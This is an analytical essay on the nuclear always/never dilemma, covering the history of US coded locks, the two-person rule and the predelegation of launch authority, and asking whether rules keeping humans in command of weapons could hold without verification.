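# The Always/Never Dilemma and Whether States Will Keep Humans in Command Without Verification

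## The always/never dilemma and the argument drawn from it

The always/never dilemma is the central problem in the command of nuclear weapons. A government wants its weapons to work every time it orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and it wants nobody ever to use them without that order. Most measures that help with one of these aims hurt the other. For example, a permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a warhead inert until someone enters the right code, so an officer cannot start a nuclear war on his own. But if an enemy missile destroys the capital and kills everyone who held the code, the lock also stops a loyal officer from firing back as his government would have wanted. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, accept that a commander who is supposed to act after losing all contact with political leaders cannot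 have his weapons locked by a PAL.

Britain seems to have given priority to ensuring that a loyal officer can launch. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* says that the Trident missiles on British submarines have no PALs. Each submarine does carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country and killed everyone in authority. Forces News reports that, as far as outsiders know, the letter can give one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the boat under American or Australian command if possible. A crew locked out of its own missiles could not carry out the first instruction. The letter could also include the code, but then the lock would do little to stop anyone aboard who could get at the letter.

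### Two demands, and a third

The name "always/never" comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, whose book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) studies how American civilians kept control of nuclear weapons. He defines the dilemma by two requirements, that weapons always launch when the leadership orders it and that they never launch without proper authorisation. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) summarises the book as saying that the "always" requirement also means the arsenal and its links to decision-makers must both survive a first attack for long enough to strike back.

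Feaver (2017), in the US Senate testimony *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, explained why a government cannot give up either side of the dilemma. If an opponent believes that a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, it has a powerful reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. A command system that goes wrong should therefore "fail safe" but must not "fail impotent". On the never side, a single detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilisation. The conflict between the two sides predates its name. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, quote the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who warned in the late 1950s that alertness, dispersal and mobility, which discourage a calculating enemy, also raise the risk of a war that nobody intended. He thought the added risk was smaller than the benefit, but still significant.

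Feaver and Geers add civilian control, the subordination of the armed forces to political leaders outside the military, and call the result a trilemma. Governments want far more civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that in the United States only the president can order nuclear use. This arrangement makes the original dilemma worse. With only one person to kill or cut off, an attacker has more reason to attempt decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership or severs its communications before it can order a response.

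Civilian control is distinct from the never side of the dilemma. Suppose a president authorises a general in advance to fire under stated conditions ("predelegation"), and the general fires under exactly those conditions. He has disobeyed nobody, but a soldier still made the decision. In Pakistan, Arceneaux observed in 2015, military dictators had governed for most of the country's nuclear history. A military ruler can guard against use he did not order as closely as any elected president, without any civilian control.

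### Accident, disobedience, and ability without authority

Weapons can go off without an order in several ways, and the remedies differ. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) defines accidental use as an unintentional launch through mishandling, poor design or some other unintended cause. Engineers can do a good deal to prevent this. Feaver told the Senate that American warheads contain sensors that inhibit detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and change in altitude of its intended use, so dropping one does not set it off.

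Unauthorised use means that the people who hold the weapons decide to use them without permission. Arceneaux gives two motives. An officer may circumvent the chain of command for his own ends, or a field commander may fire to prevent defeat when he sees enemy forces about to overrun his position. The field commander is much harder to screen out in advance because he is not disloyal and may believe he is doing what his government would want.

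Software fits this scheme badly. A program that launches a weapon because it misread a radar return has not disobeyed anyone, and it may have run exactly as written. The wider term "unordered use" covers any use of force that the political leadership did not order, whether the cause is an accident, a disobedient officer or a machine.

The dilemma rests on a distinction that *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) makes at the start of its survey of the nine nuclear-armed states, that "authority is not the same thing as ability". *Pressing the Button*, a shorter article by Lewis and Tertrais from the same year, calls authority a legal or political concept and ability a physical and military one. In most if not all nuclear-armed states, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability. The president may order a strike, but the missiles are in the hands of launch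 crews who may not decide to fire them. Authority is conveyed by an authentication code, which proves that the person giving an order has the right to give it, and ability by an enabling code, which unlocks the weapon. A crew needs the first code to have a valid order and the second to have a usable weapon.

Every state must at some point give military units the ability to use its nuclear weapons, because soldiers fire the missiles. In their chapter of Narang and Sagan's collection, Arceneaux and Feaver distinguish three types of control by when this happens. Under delegative control, units can physically use the weapons even in peacetime, and the state relies almost entirely on their professionalism. Under conditional control, the central leadership keeps the ability until early in a crisis, then passes it down quickly, when uncertainty is greatest. Under assertive control, the leadership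 keeps it until late in a crisis, which gives the best protection against unordered use but leaves the arsenal most exposed to decapitation. Arceneaux's 2023 paper classes Russia and North Korea as conditional and China as assertive.

### Human control, and what a rival can see of it

Armed forces now build automation into weapons and command systems, which raises the same questions about machines that governments used to ask about officers. A human is "in the loop" when a weapon cannot engage a target until a person has selected and authorised it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces that wording to a 2012 United States Department of Defense definition. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not need that person's input to choose or attack a target. The difference matters most when time is short, because a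 weapon with a human on the loop will fire unless that person intervenes in time.

A human-control rule, agreed between states or declared by one of them, requires a person to authorise specified uses of force. Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping a rule, for instance with inspectors or satellites. A self-enforcing rule needs no outside enforcer, because each party keeps it for its own benefit. For example, drivers keep to their side of the road mostly for their own safety, and would do so without police.

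Verifying that humans remain in command looks very difficult. A missile leaves the silo in the same way whether an officer or a program launched it. The difference lies in the wiring, code and standing orders inside a command post, and an engineer could change the code the day after an inspector left. Even a camera in the room would not show whether a human was in command, because a person who approves every recommendation on the screen looks much like a person who decides.

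States also have reasons to hide these arrangements, because an enemy who knew how launch orders travel would know where to interrupt them. In 1995, a peer asked whether Britain's Trident missiles would carry coded locks and how the government could verify who controlled them, and the minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on such matters (Hansard 1995). Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), notes that much of a state's command system is unobservable because states rarely leave their peacetime postures, so analysts assume or infer the rest. The information governments disclose is also unreliable. The Nautilus Institute's *France Nuclear Command Control and Communications* warns that most accounts come from the executive branch, and that historians have found several cases in which those accounts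 overstated how centralised the ability to use the weapons was. The United States is a partial exception. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, says that it has released doctrine, testimony and declassified documents on a scale no other nuclear power matches, which is also why so much of the evidence on the dilemma is American. These observations concern command systems in general. Whether a person or a program gives the final authorisation is a finer detail, and probably even harder to observe.

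### The argument in five steps

If nobody can check a human-control rule, it would be very convenient if nobody needed to. The never side of the dilemma suggests a reason to think so. Governments already dread losing control of their own forces, and that dread might do the work of an inspector. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Political leaders fear unordered use of their own weapons.
2. Handing decisions to machines or to subordinates makes unordered use likelier.
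3. That added risk costs a state more than delegation gains it in speed or in certainty of retaliation.
4. So each state keeps humans in command, whatever its rival does.
5. So a rule that requires human command needs no verification.

The argument has some expert and official support. Feaver told the Senate that engineers have been able to build a launch system with no human element for decades, and that the leaders of each period have seen the idea as "foolhardy in the extreme". China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, quoted by the Arms Control Association, says that weapons must remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", which is the never side of the dilemma given as a reason for the rule. Neither source says that the rule could work without verification, which is a much stronger claim.

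Leaders' sacrifices to prevent unordered use are much better evidence of fear than their declarations, which require no sacrifice. If a government accepted slower weapons, paid for locks, or fought its own generals over who should hold the warheads, it was afraid. Who was afraid also matters. A head of government may worry about a rogue launch while the officers who design and run the system worry more about an order that never arrives, and the officers' worry may decide what gets built.

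The claim that delegation makes unordered use more likely needs evidence from records of accidents, false alarms and near misses under both tight and loose control. Evidence about human subordinates may not apply to machines, because a program cannot panic or mutiny as an officer can, but it can repeat one error across a whole force before anyone notices. A ruler who distrusts his generals might even consider software more obedient, and would then have no wish to keep a human at the controls despite intensely fearing unordered use. Tight control also has hazards. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly higher commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to devise work-arounds, which the higher commanders may not know about or fully understand. As a result, a system that looks assertive on paper can operate differently in the field.

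Whether the risk outweighs the gain is a judgement about two disasters, and few leaders have written down how they weighed them, so their choices under pressure are better evidence. The most useful cases are governments that seriously expected decapitation, because they had the most to gain from delegation. If they kept launch decisions to themselves anyway, that supports the argument's third step, and if they predelegated or automated those decisions, that counts against it. A government with a secure arsenal and plenty of warning time gives up little by keeping humans in command, so its restraint is weak evidence.

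The words "whatever its rival does" make the fourth step much stronger than the third. A state might prefer human command while its rival moves at human speed, but change its mind once the rival's weapons leave it four minutes to decide. Evidence that both sides kept humans in command at the same time cannot distinguish a fixed preference from one that depends on what the other side does. Distinguishing them requires episodes in which one side sped up, dispersed or automated, a record of how the other side responded, and some account of the payoffs each faced.

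The last step would follow directly if the fourth held for every state in every crisis, because no state's choice would then depend on what its rival had done. A looser test is to look at restraints that nuclear-armed states have kept without inspection. The value of each case as evidence depends on whether the state would have gained by cheating. If it had no reason to break its promise, the case is very weak evidence that states will keep promises they do have reason to break.

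## How locks, codes and custody prevent unordered use

The United States has tried most of the known ways to prevent unordered use, and it has released enough information to show the drawbacks of each. An arsenal needs several of them at once because they guard against different people and events. For example, a switch can keep a burning bomb from exploding, and a code can stop a mutinous colonel from setting one off.

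### Keeping the pieces apart

The oldest method was to keep the weapons away from soldiers. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned and stored the American bombs, and the air force could have them only if the president released them. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody and President Truman refused. Civilian custody guards against the whole military, including a senior general who decides by himself that war has begun, and it does more for civilian control than any lock. But if civilians have to hand over the bombs at the start of a war, the bombers leave late, and an enemy who hits a handful of depots first leaves the bombers without weapons. These risks grew once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and during the 1950s presidents moved most of the stockpile into military hands.

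A government can also store a weapon in pieces. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes how the first American bombs kept their fissile material in a separate capsule, which the bomber's crew inserted on the way to the target and removed if the mission was called off. Without the capsule, the bomb held only conventional explosive. Keeping the parts separate guards against accidents on the ground and makes theft harder, but a thief who got both parts would have a working weapon, and the protection ends when the capsule is inserted. In 1952 aircraft began to carry bombs under their wings, where the crew could not reach them, so engineers built a motorised screw to insert the capsule. In 1957 the United States gave up separate capsules and began to build its weapons sealed and complete.

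Storing whole warheads apart from their missiles applies the same idea on a larger scale. A missile crew with no warheads cannot start a nuclear war without help from the unit that guards the warheads and the unit that moves them. Outside analysts have long believed that China, India and Pakistan kept most of their warheads this way in peacetime, although China seems to be moving away from it. Separate storage makes it much harder to ensure that the weapons can always be used when ordered, because joining warheads to missiles takes hours, the depots are obvious targets, and an enemy satellite may see the trucks. A government that fears a surprise attack will therefore want to join them early in a crisis, which removes the protection against unordered use when officers are most frightened.

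### A second person, and a signal that accidents cannot imitate

The two-person rule guards against an insider acting alone. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher, describes it as a requirement that two qualified people watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or the equipment that controls them. A launch requires both to act.

The two-person rule is popular because it greatly reduces the risk of an unordered launch (the "never" side) while only slightly raising the risk that a genuine order fails (the "always" side). Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in 10,000 would launch without an order if he could, and that one in 100 would fail to carry out a genuine order. If two officers must act together and their failings are independent, the chance of an unordered launch falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, while the chance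 that a genuine order fails rises from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100.

But the calculation depends heavily on the two people judging independently. Two officers in the same bunker see the same false warning on the same screen, and a field commander who thinks the enemy is about to overrun him probably has a deputy who thinks so too. The two-person rule also relies on people following it when unsupervised. Blair says that Minuteman missile crew members regularly slept on duty, leaving one person awake at the controls, and that the Air Force tolerated it.

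Neither officer can do anything about a plane crash. Elliott counts dozens of accidents involving American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In two of them, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosive inside the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Early designers had often assumed that a fire would happen to melt the solder in a way that disabled the weapon. Later designers wanted something more predictable, so they combined strong links and weak links.

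Engineers enclose the parts that set off the detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The only way through is a strong link, a mechanical switch that moves when it receives one particular pattern, typically of 24 separate events. Designers choose a pattern that lightning or a short circuit would be very unlikely to produce, and the switch jams if it receives a wrong one. Most weapons have two strong links in a row. One responds to a signal that a person sends deliberately, and the other to the motion of a real flight. Weak links are parts that the weapon needs to explode but that fail early under stress. One example is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak links should fail before the barrier or the strong links do, leaving the weapon unable to explode.

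The American standard is that an accident such as a fire or crash should have less than one chance in a million of causing a nuclear detonation. Engineers credit a single strong-link switch with keeping the risk to one in a thousand, so two independent switches give 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This calculation also depends on independence, so designers build the two switches in quite different ways, as Elliott explains, to make it unlikely that whatever breaks one will break the other.

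These devices interfere very little with the always side of the dilemma, because the right signal opens them immediately and no president or headquarters has to supply anything secret. But they can still make a weapon less reliable. The W47, the warhead on the first American submarine missiles, had a neutron-absorbing safety wire in its core that a mechanism had to pull out before use. The wire grew brittle in storage and tended to snap as it came out, so for a time much of the submarine fleet carried warheads that might not have worked. Safety features can also add size and weight. Elliott notes that the designers of the W88, a later submarine warhead, considered an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident but left it out because it was too big and heavy.

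### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) needs a secret code, whereas a strong link needs only a pattern that is unlikely to occur by chance. The PAL guards against use by thieves, allied air forces and disobedient American officers. A switch inside the weapon interrupts a circuit needed for arming until the correct code is entered. A distant headquarters can therefore withhold the ability to use a weapon from the people who have it.

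The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Some covered the socket where a soldier had to insert an arming plug. Later locks let the government split the combination between two people, which built the two-person rule into the hardware. In the 1960s engineers introduced electromechanical switches with four-digit codes, which a crew entered through a portable device or, on some aircraft, from the cockpit. Later six-digit models allowed only a few wrong attempts. More recent PALs accept several codes for different purposes. A single message can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked, and another code can permanently disable a weapon. The newest type uses a twelve-digit code.

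A lock is of little use if someone can work around it. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory abandoned the idea of an indestructible lock and set out to build a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with the PAL. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. A modern weapon that detects tampering or too many wrong codes becomes useless until the factory rebuilds it. This keeps a thief from using the weapon, but it can also leave a loyal crew without it in wartime if they enter the wrong code too many times.

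The larger risk on the always side is losing the codes in a decapitation strike, and that risk depends on who holds them. Sharing them further down the chain of command reduces it but, as Elliott notes, makes a leak or an unordered detonation more likely. The same PAL can therefore support assertive control or something close to delegative control. A government can move from one to the other with a phone call, so an inspector who counted the locks would learn very little about who could fire the weapons.

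### Allied airfields and Kennedy's order

Elliott says the United States first put PALs on missiles to stop its allies from using them. By 1960 American nuclear weapons were spread across NATO bases in Europe, many of them meant for allied aircraft in wartime, though the law required the United States to keep possession of them. Late that year members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory. They found allied fighter-bombers ready on the runway with working nuclear bombs attached and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one airfield the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told them he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

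Representative Chet Holifield recalled the trip in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said American custody had been "just a token", and he worried about spies, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with a shaky government. Agnew had suggested a coded electronic device, with Americans holding the master control. The AEC's laboratories began work on it soon after the trip.

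The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, saw no need for it. They argued that no single device was likely to improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given what the forces there had to do. In July 1961 a State Department lawyer, John Pender, reviewed one of their papers on custody. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of a briefing by the National Security Archive, says he was not surprised that the Chiefs found all well and wanted no changes, but was disturbed by the paper's tone. The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018) quotes his feeling that commanders under attack would fire "almost automatically" without waiting for the president. This was one lawyer's impression of a paper, and it doesn't show that any commander planned to do so.

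According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for PALs were under way. In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on what the locks could do. It survives as an attachment to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

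Wiesner listed four purposes a lock might serve, each technically harder to achieve than the last. The first was to stop a single "psychotic" individual, and the second was to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control. The third was to prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during high tension or combat. The fourth was to make weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them by force. He thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first purpose, and that only a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with could fully achieve the fourth. He expected the locks then available to give "probably decisive" protection against the lone individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops.

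He then set out five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost about $2.9 million and be finished in June 1963. The largest covered every nuclear weapon held by NATO forces in Europe, including American forces, along with those in Britain and on American carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy ordered the largest on 6 June 1962. The sum was trivial for a government that spent around $50 billion a year on defence, so the halt in deliveries and the quarrel with the Chiefs are better evidence of how afraid he was.

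Wiesner also offered the Chiefs some flexibility. He wrote that any level of command could hold the codes, and that if circumstances demanded it, the government could give them to the American soldiers guarding the weapons, restoring exactly the previous readiness and level of control. The locks would therefore let Kennedy keep tight control, while he or a later president could still relax it in a crisis.

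General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained in the September 1962 session why this did not satisfy him. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and he did not want a device rushed into service to leave American troops unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield, whose committee had started the push for locks, partly agreed. The committee thought the administration had gone too far by locking weapons on American ships, where the devices might cause delay and no ally could reach the weapons. Although its members were civilians with no bureaucratic stake in the services' independence, they wanted locks against allies much more than against Americans.

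### Fifteen years of catching up

The Cuban missile crisis began four months after Kennedy's order, before the locks had reached the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Americans controlled the warheads, but Turkey controlled the missiles. Kennedy evidently feared unordered use, and without the locks he could rely only on a verbal instruction to prevent it. He had the Joint Chiefs tell the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the president's explicit permission.

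In March 1963 the government gave the PAL programme the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. Some weapons still never got a lock. OpEdNews says that PALs were too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear gun for the infantry. Its crews would have been close to the front, and so among the most likely to have to choose between firing without permission and being overrun. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many short-range American weapons still had no PALs. Fitting them took about two more years. In 1981 roughly half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, and the last of those locks went out of use in about 1987.

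Officers came to accept PALs partly because the locks let commanders spread weapons over many sites in a crisis without giving up control of them. Dispersed weapons were harder to destroy in one attack. In that respect PALs also served the "always" side of the dilemma, and the Chiefs' claim that one device could not improve both safety and readiness was too strong.

Kennedy's order also applied only to NATO's forces, leaving out the weapons that could do the most damage, the bombers and long-range missiles that Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated from the United States. General Horace Wade, who served under SAC's commander Thomas Power, later said he used to worry that Power was unstable and, under certain conditions, could launch the force. If leaders had ranked weapons by the harm an unordered launch could do, they would have put Power's missiles ahead of a fighter-bomber in Germany. SAC's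 bombers and missiles did not get comparable coded controls until 1976 and 1977.

### The dispute over eight zeros

The Minuteman, a long-range missile that the United States first deployed in 1962, appeared to have a lock. Launch crews in underground control centres each had a panel of eight thumbwheels that fed a code to the missiles. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that SAC had deliberately set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about a lock obstructing a wartime order than about an unauthorised launch. When he was a launch officer in the early 1970s, he wrote, the checklist required crews to confirm that every wheel was set to zero. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had told Blair that he personally saw to it that the locks were installed, and he was outraged to hear that everyone knew the combination.

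The Air Force denied the claim ten years later, after the House Armed Services Committee asked about it. It told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The blog Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the Air Force also said crews must first unlock a missile and then command it to launch from two separate control centres, with codes that the centres do not store.

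In his 2015 rebuttal, Blair quoted Air Force manuals. According to the June 1973 manual, the thumbwheels stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions". A crew might still have dialled in a different code for a launch, but Blair says the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering a code, only for turning the switch that unlocked the missiles. The March 1978 version did have such a step. SAC had replaced the panels in 1977, and according to its official history for that year, the purpose included "removing the launch enable code" from the control centres, which implies that the code had been there before.

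Blair seems to be right on the main point, that before 1977 a Minuteman crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's description of codes that come from outside fits the system after 1977, and its denial may be true in a narrow sense, since nobody ever launched a Minuteman in war. Blair's account of the 1960s is less secure, because his first-hand knowledge covers only the early 1970s. Perhaps nobody ever installed the lock McNamara had in mind. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argued that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems", which block a missile's launch but don't lock its warhead. Elliott points out that an eight-digit code matches none of the usual PAL types. The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman* describes a Defense Department memorandum of August 1963 that postponed any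 decision on PALs for the missile until a feasibility study was ready.

If Blair reported him accurately, McNamara was wrong for decades about missiles owned by the department he had run. A foreign government trying to check the same thing would have had much less information.

The change in 1977 came from SAC's wish to save money by employing fewer launch officers. This meant more frequent shifts, so SAC decided to let one member of each pair nap on duty. That would have left one person awake next to a working launch system, and SAC took away the code to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. This finally gave the Minuteman force a real technical barrier to unauthorised launch. Blair had been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks since 1974, and his letters may have helped, but the passage he quotes from SAC's history mentions only the sleeping crewmen.

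### Submarines

American missile submarines went to sea in 1960 and had no PALs for more than three decades. The Navy argued, reasonably, that no foreign soldiers served aboard, that thieves could not easily reach a weapon under the ocean, and that radio contact with a submerged boat was slow and unreliable. If a message carrying the unlock code were lost, a submarine could not fire its missiles, and submarines were the part of the arsenal most likely to survive a surprise attack. Instead of a code, the Navy relied on a procedure that required the captain, the executive officer and much of the crew to take part, using keys held in different places. This procedure applies the two-person rule to a whole ship and has the same weakness: it does little to prevent an unordered launch if the crew share a mistaken belief about what has happened on land.

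In about 1997, the US Navy added a coded control to its submarines, so a crew now needs a code from outside the boat to launch. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then and the danger of a surprise attack was at its lowest in decades, so the lock added much less risk that a crew would be unable to launch when ordered. Britain, whose submarines are now its only nuclear force, has still not added such a control.

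No treaty required these American controls, and no Soviet inspector checked them. Fear of unordered use was enough to make a government accept delays in using its own weapons while its rival watched for weakness, which supports the first step of the argument for a self-enforcing rule. The government acted fastest where it feared that foreigners might use the weapons, and took years where the armed services objected. It put locks last on the forces that mattered most in a surprise attack.

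## Why leaders delegate launch authority or automate retaliation

Nuclear weapons with coded locks can be used only if someone survives to send the code. During the Cold War, both superpowers feared that nobody would. American presidents signed orders in advance that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking first, and the Soviet Union built a system that could pass the decision to a few officers in a bunker. Both governments knew that these arrangements raised the risk of nuclear use that no leader had ordered.

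### Decapitation and its remedies

Decapitation attracts an attacker because it needs few weapons. Destroying a thousand missiles in their silos takes at least a thousand warheads, but a few dozen that hit the capital, the main command posts and their radio stations might stop anyone from ordering a launch. It can also happen fast. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps ten minutes or less. Feaver and Geers quote a 1978 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on a president caught in Washington. He could command the forces until the attack killed him, or he could try to escape and survive, "but not both".

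One remedy is to build communications that survive an attack, but Feaver and Geers think that protecting them against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, even if it were possible. Another is to rely on the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. But most of these people work in the same city, and few know enough about the plans to run a nuclear war. Command could instead pass through the defence secretary to senior officers. But a general might then take over while the vice president was alive but out of contact, and both would believe they were in charge when contact was restored.

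A president can also fire before the enemy's missiles land, which strategists call launch on warning. He keeps the decision, but he has only minutes to make it and relies on sensors that have given false alarms. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to a launch-on-warning option recently added to the American war plan. He thought the warning systems were not good enough (National Security Archive, 2019). President Reagan later kept the option, partly to leave Moscow "uncertain" about what he would do.

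Predelegation is cheaper than any of these. The president gives a few commanders written orders to follow if they cannot reach him. Feaver and Geers prefer this to the other ways of replacing a dead president. Legal authority stays with an elected leader, who can make the conditions as narrow as he likes, and the commander's authority ends when contact returns.

### What Eisenhower authorised

President Eisenhower first delegated authority for air defence, giving advance permission in the mid-1950s to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. These weapons had to be fired within minutes to be useful. They would have exploded mostly over American and Canadian territory, so using them by mistake was less likely to start a war than mistakenly striking Russia. The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* quotes a 1956 national policy paper that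 let the president decide what further authority to give in advance.

Eisenhower soon delegated much more authority. On 22 May 1957 he signed guidelines that let commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency, for example if a nuclear attack on the United States had begun and nobody could reach him. An earlier draft, described in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* from The President and the Bomb, would have let commanders use only the necessary weapons against only the necessary military targets, and required them to report to the president immediately afterwards.

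Turning the guidelines into instructions took more than two years, largely because Eisenhower kept correcting the drafts. The National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) describes a meeting in June 1958 at which he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the weapons on their soil or expel the American forces. In November 1959 Eisenhower asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to brief the commanders in person so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

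The final 23-page document covered a missile launch from a submarine against the United States, a nuclear attack on American territory, an attack on a major American force, and a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied. The commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or the president's successor.

These conditions were meant to exclude border skirmishes, but they didn't require the enemy to use nuclear weapons first. If the Soviet army had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. Eisenhower had reservations but accepted this because NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons early in a big European war, and because he thought the Soviet leaders would not start a war that would destroy them.

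Each commander then received his own version. The one for Strategic Air Command (SAC), which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied if procedures approved by the president confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The censor removed the passage on what he could do next. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also published by the State Department, required the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This sensible precaution could not apply to missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch.

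### Why the commander must be able to disobey

According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held authority of this kind at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. To use it, each commander also had to be able to issue an order that the crews below him would accept as genuine, without needing a code, a key or confirmation from Washington.

A commander who can order a launch after the president's death can also order one while the president is alive. The crews would see the same valid order in both cases. Feaver and Geers write that he must be able to make an unauthorised use look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Because locks and the two-person rule restrain only the crews, the only safeguard against the commander is his own integrity. A president cannot remove this risk by drafting better conditions, because they define the commander's authority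 but don't prevent him from exceeding it.

General Curtis LeMay, who built up Strategic Air Command, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed he had that power in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower's published conditions did not allow a first strike of that kind.

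Authority also spread further down than Eisenhower had intended. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied command arrangements in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days. This meant that Felt regularly met one of the conditions for using his delegated authority, even in peacetime. He had given similar authority to his own subordinates, who often lost contact with Hawaii. Eisenhower seems to have thought that lost contact would mean something terrible had happened, but in the Pacific the cause was often poor radio reception.

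Kennedy left advance authority in place even though he feared that nuclear weapons might be used without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, while he worried about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, General Lauris Norstad, the allied commander in Europe, already had authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Kennedy was guarding against both unauthorized use and a failure to respond to an attack, and he tightened control over weapons that foreigners might seize while leaving it looser for a general he trusted.

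### "Furtherance"

In March 1964 President Johnson approved an updated version of the instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance", on the understanding that it was basically the same as the one Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) reproduces the record of a meeting on 14 October 1968 at which Johnson's advisers told him about its flaws.

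If an attack killed the president, or nobody could find him, the plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was small, accidental or entirely conventional. The advisers wanted commanders to have the option to strike just one country, to limit their response, and to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old plan, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the new instructions the next day.

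For at least four years, the standing orders could have led to the killing of many millions of Chinese people for something China had not done. By 1963 the main war plan let a president spare China, but apparently nobody had added that option to the orders that applied when there was no president. Even the Joint Chiefs, who were supposed to care most about being able to retaliate, thought the orders went too far. The mistake probably lasted so long because so few people could read the orders. The National Security Archive says that even people writing top-secret studies on the weaknesses of American command systems could not freely discuss the orders.

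Historians began writing about predelegation in the early 1980s, but documentary proof came out only in 1998, when the National Security Archive published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*. A Soviet government that wanted to know whether only the American president could start a nuclear war would have had to find out from spies.

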